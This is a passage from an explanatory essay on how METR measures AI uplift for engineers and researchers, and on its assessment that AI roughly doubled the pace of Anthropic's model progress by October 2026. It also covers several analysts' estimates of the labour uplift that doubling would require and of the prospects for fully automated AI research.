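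If code changes were instead useful only alongside documents in the old ratio of one to five, the engineer would keep the old mix and the gain in value would be only 1.67.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the general case, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to produce as much value as possible, and AI shortens some of those tasks. Uplift in value is then at least as large as uplift on old tasks, because the person could keep the old mix of tasks and switches only for something better. It is no larger than uplift on new tasks, because that ratio counts the full time the new work would have taken before AI, and the person would not have chosen that work if it took that long.

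This ordering can fail if people misjudge where AI helps them, as the developers in the first trial did. It can also fail if people use AI on a task to learn how to use it, even though it slows them down for now.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. In the note on Anthropic's code output, METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers the possibility that AI speeds up writing some low-stakes code more than twentyfold, though that code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. At a twentyfold speedup, an hour spent on such code would produce as much value as one to four hours of ordinary coding without AI.

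The tasks in both of METR's trials probably fall somewhere between old and new. Developers chose them before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, but they already knew what AI could do and had a fair chance of being allowed to use it. As agents improved, some developers changed the kind of work they attempted, so even an unbiased estimate of time saved in the second trial could have differed from the value gained.

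### Measuring uplift without a no-AI group

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In February 2026, METR researcher Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in a month of using the coding agent Claude Code. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. Deng divided this by the time the staff spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. Time spent on parallel sessions counted only once.

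The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across people. Deng treats each person's figure as a soft upper limit on their uplift. Transcripts record only the work that people chose to give to AI, so selection biases the figures upward, the opposite of its effect in the second trial. Hours spent on other work, such as meetings, lower the overall gain.

Cadillac tasks also inflate the figures. About half of the eight code changes that one staff member reviewed would not have existed without AI. The method also leaves out any ten-minute stretch that a person spent reading the agent's code without typing. The model's estimates were rough too. In a check of 34 cases, they were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, and were more often too long than too short. Deng thinks they can still distinguish no time saving from a tenfold or hundredfold one.

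Transcripts show when people run several agents at once, which METR's trials handled badly. The person with the largest time saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while nobody else averaged much more than 1.5. Deng suspects that working this way increases the time saved, and that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate what AI can do for them. But the tasks people add to keep several agents busy may be less valuable.

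Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked them directly about the value of their work with AI. One question was how long they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as their last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median answer for speed was 3 times. We would expect this gap if people were spending some of the time they saved on less valuable work.

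These figures are beliefs, and METR had already shown that such beliefs can be very wrong. Looking back, the median respondent estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, but METR's first trial, with different people, was measuring a slowdown at about that time. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. They may also have overreacted to it, or AI may help less with the work they do.

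The respondents didn't represent technical workers in general either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents came through METR's own contacts. A survey's main advantage is that it is cheap enough to repeat, including inside AI companies. METR wants to question the same people again, which would show whether the growth they predict, from 2 times in March 2026 to 2.5 times a year later, matches what they later report.

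The newest method again uses random assignment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a staff note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task of speeding up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. Each participant was assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

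With a fixed task, participants can't withhold the jobs that AI does best or switch to less valuable ones. Nobody has to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers refused to join the second trial. But the pilot compares two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. Fable 5's uplift over no AI would be about 2.7 if people without AI would have needed 12 hours to reach the same result, and about 1.4 if they would have needed six.

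The task is also easy to check, and such tasks suit AI best, so the gain might be much smaller for someone deciding which experiment to run. Repeating the comparison with each new model on a wider range of tasks could show whether uplift is still growing, but measuring total uplift would require a group that works without AI. METR has suggested that shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade enough people to work without it.

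## Whether AI is speeding up a whole company's research

Even a precise measure of uplift would not show how fast a company's models are improving, and the companies hold most of the data that could. METR has come closest to that data at Anthropic, where it has reviewed two risk reports, the second as part of an eleven-week study of the company's research.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about the risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge their speed with AI. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion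 on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

By the next report, on 14 August, the question had become whether AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than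 "less than two".

The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning line in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

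- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
- The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Because the threshold is worded with "expects" and "plausibly", Anthropic can reach it without proof that progress has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking personally, thought it already had.

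### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's view of the August report came from a larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews. The team saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, AI use, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described METR's access as "employee-like", but Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic also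 dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Even full publication might not have settled the question, because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

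METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. These disclosures matter more than they would for an ordinary study because readers have to trust METR's judgement where they cannot see its evidence.

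### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index puts models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests. Epoch's version does this by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

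Here α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the curve to many models and benchmarks gives each model a capability value, C. Acceleration is the yearly rise in C after a given date divided by the yearly rise before it. If Anthropic's best models had gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9.

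METR found this ratio with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period began in March 2024. By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in nearly two years at its earlier pace.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. Analysts can't observe a benchmark's difficulty directly, so they infer it from the scores. If the hardest benchmarks are further apart than analysts assume, models that have mastered them have improved more than the index shows. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling), and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the public benchmark data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated,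 which makes the newest models the hardest to place on the scale.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Data from unreleased models strengthened the case that the pace of progress had changed. To put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, METR dated each one from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Including the newer internal models makes that reading harder to defend and raises the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic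 system card.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, as METR recognised, and a slow start makes any later increase look larger. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so an acceleration of 1.9 over METR's baseline could be smaller when measured against Anthropic's.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate also drew on the redacted evidence, so the weak public figures don't refute it. But AI has improved most reliably on well-specified tasks, and METR's tests of judgement give some reason to doubt that its other research skills have kept pace.

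### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, when the pace first increased.

Only some of its reasons are public. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. These accounts make it believable that AI helped a lot, but they don't support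 80% over, say, 40%.

Anthropic's models began to improve roughly twice as fast in late 2025, but this may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning rather than from AI speeding up the company's research. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

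The OpenAI case shows that a company's progress can double, and stay doubled, without much help from AI agents. It also fits METR's view of late 2025. METR disagrees about what sustained the pace a year later, and the evidence that might show which explanation is right is largely redacted.

AI still contributed mostly by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

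### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra worked backwards from how fast the models are improving and concluded that if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Suppose training compute and better algorithms each contribute half of normal progress, or 0.5 out of a total of 1. If training compute still contributes 0.5, doubling the total to 2 requires algorithms to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before.

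Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute doesn't grow any faster than before, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times the labour. For an overall acceleration of *a*, the required uplift is (2*a* − 1)²:

| Overall acceleration due to AI | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift required |
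|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times |
| 1.8 | 2.6 times as fast | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 3 times as fast | 9 times |
| 3 | 5 times as fast | 25 times |

The row for 1.8 corresponds to METR's central judgement with 80% of the increase credited to AI. Small changes in the estimated acceleration greatly change the answer, and Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9 instead of a single figure.

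Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Normally, hiring and new chips make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Leaving chips aside, suppose the next improvement gets 20% harder to find each year and the workforce grows by 20% to match. If algorithms progress three times as fast, three years of added difficulty arrive in one, and improvements become 1.2³ ≈ 1.73 times as hard to find. The human workforce has still grown by only 20%, so AI's uplift has to rise by another 44% that year to maintain the new pace. After several months of faster progress, AI's uplift must therefore be higher than it was when the faster progress began.

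A tenfold uplift on this definition means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, reading, talking and coding for every day that passes, which is worth more than having ten times as many colleagues. Cotra notes that the figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. But people can be 12 times faster at the tasks they give to AI without being 12 times faster at everything, and METR's trials show that such self-reports are unreliable.

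Other estimates are lower. METR researcher Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, if the code was of similar quality, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. On Cotra's assumptions, exactly doubling researchers' output would make models improve only about 1.2 times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were making its employees even four times as fast across all their activities.

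Part of the disagreement could disappear if experiment compute also grew faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute.

Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times the labour. If compute grows in step with AI's uplift, tripling both is enough. In that case, AI labour accounts for about 55% of the joint gain and compute for about 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, which is why Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

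This argument rests on incentives and doesn't use Anthropic's actual figures for experiment compute. Chips are scarce, and a company that wants to run more experiments may have to take chips from training or from paying customers, so experiment compute may have grown by much less than AI's uplift. How to divide the credit between AI and compute also depends partly on definitions. If the extra chips were worth using only because AI could write the experiments, neither would have produced the full gain alone, and one could reasonably say that AI caused most of it. The distinction still matters for regulation, because the more the acceleration depends on experiment compute, the more a limit on that compute would slow it down.

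### Earlier automation and the chance of an explosion

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a simple model predicting that AI would do 99% of AI R&D by around 2032. The evidence from Anthropic has led some people to expect this much sooner. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

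That extrapolation combines two claims which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks we should keep apart. One is that AI will fully automate AI R&D soon. Davidson considers METR's assessment strong evidence for this, since AI is already better at research than Davidson had realised and is improving faster. The other is that progress will keep accelerating after full automation, even with a fixed supply of chips. For this, Davidson finds the evidence only moderate, because each link in the loop has to be strong enough:

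- **From capability to labour.** A moderate rise in the capabilities index seems to have produced a large rise in the amount of useful research labour, so Davidson now thinks this link much stronger than before.
- **From labour to research effort.** Extra labour helps only if researchers can still test their ideas. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress without faster compute growth rules out the view that compute is already a strict bottleneck, but it could still become one later.
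- **From research effort to capability.** Some recent progress came because improvements such as reinforcement learning were easier to find than expected. Davidson takes this as slight evidence that research effort yields more than previously thought.

Davidson's reasoning about bottlenecks assumes that only labour has accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute has too, Anthropic's progress is much weaker evidence of what AI labour could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a company that keeps adding chips could go a year without meeting a bottleneck that would soon stop a company with a fixed supply.

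METR's economists had estimated earlier in 2026 that the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Davidson thinks it could still go either way. Even without an explosion, full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, and Davidson doubts that society could cope with that.
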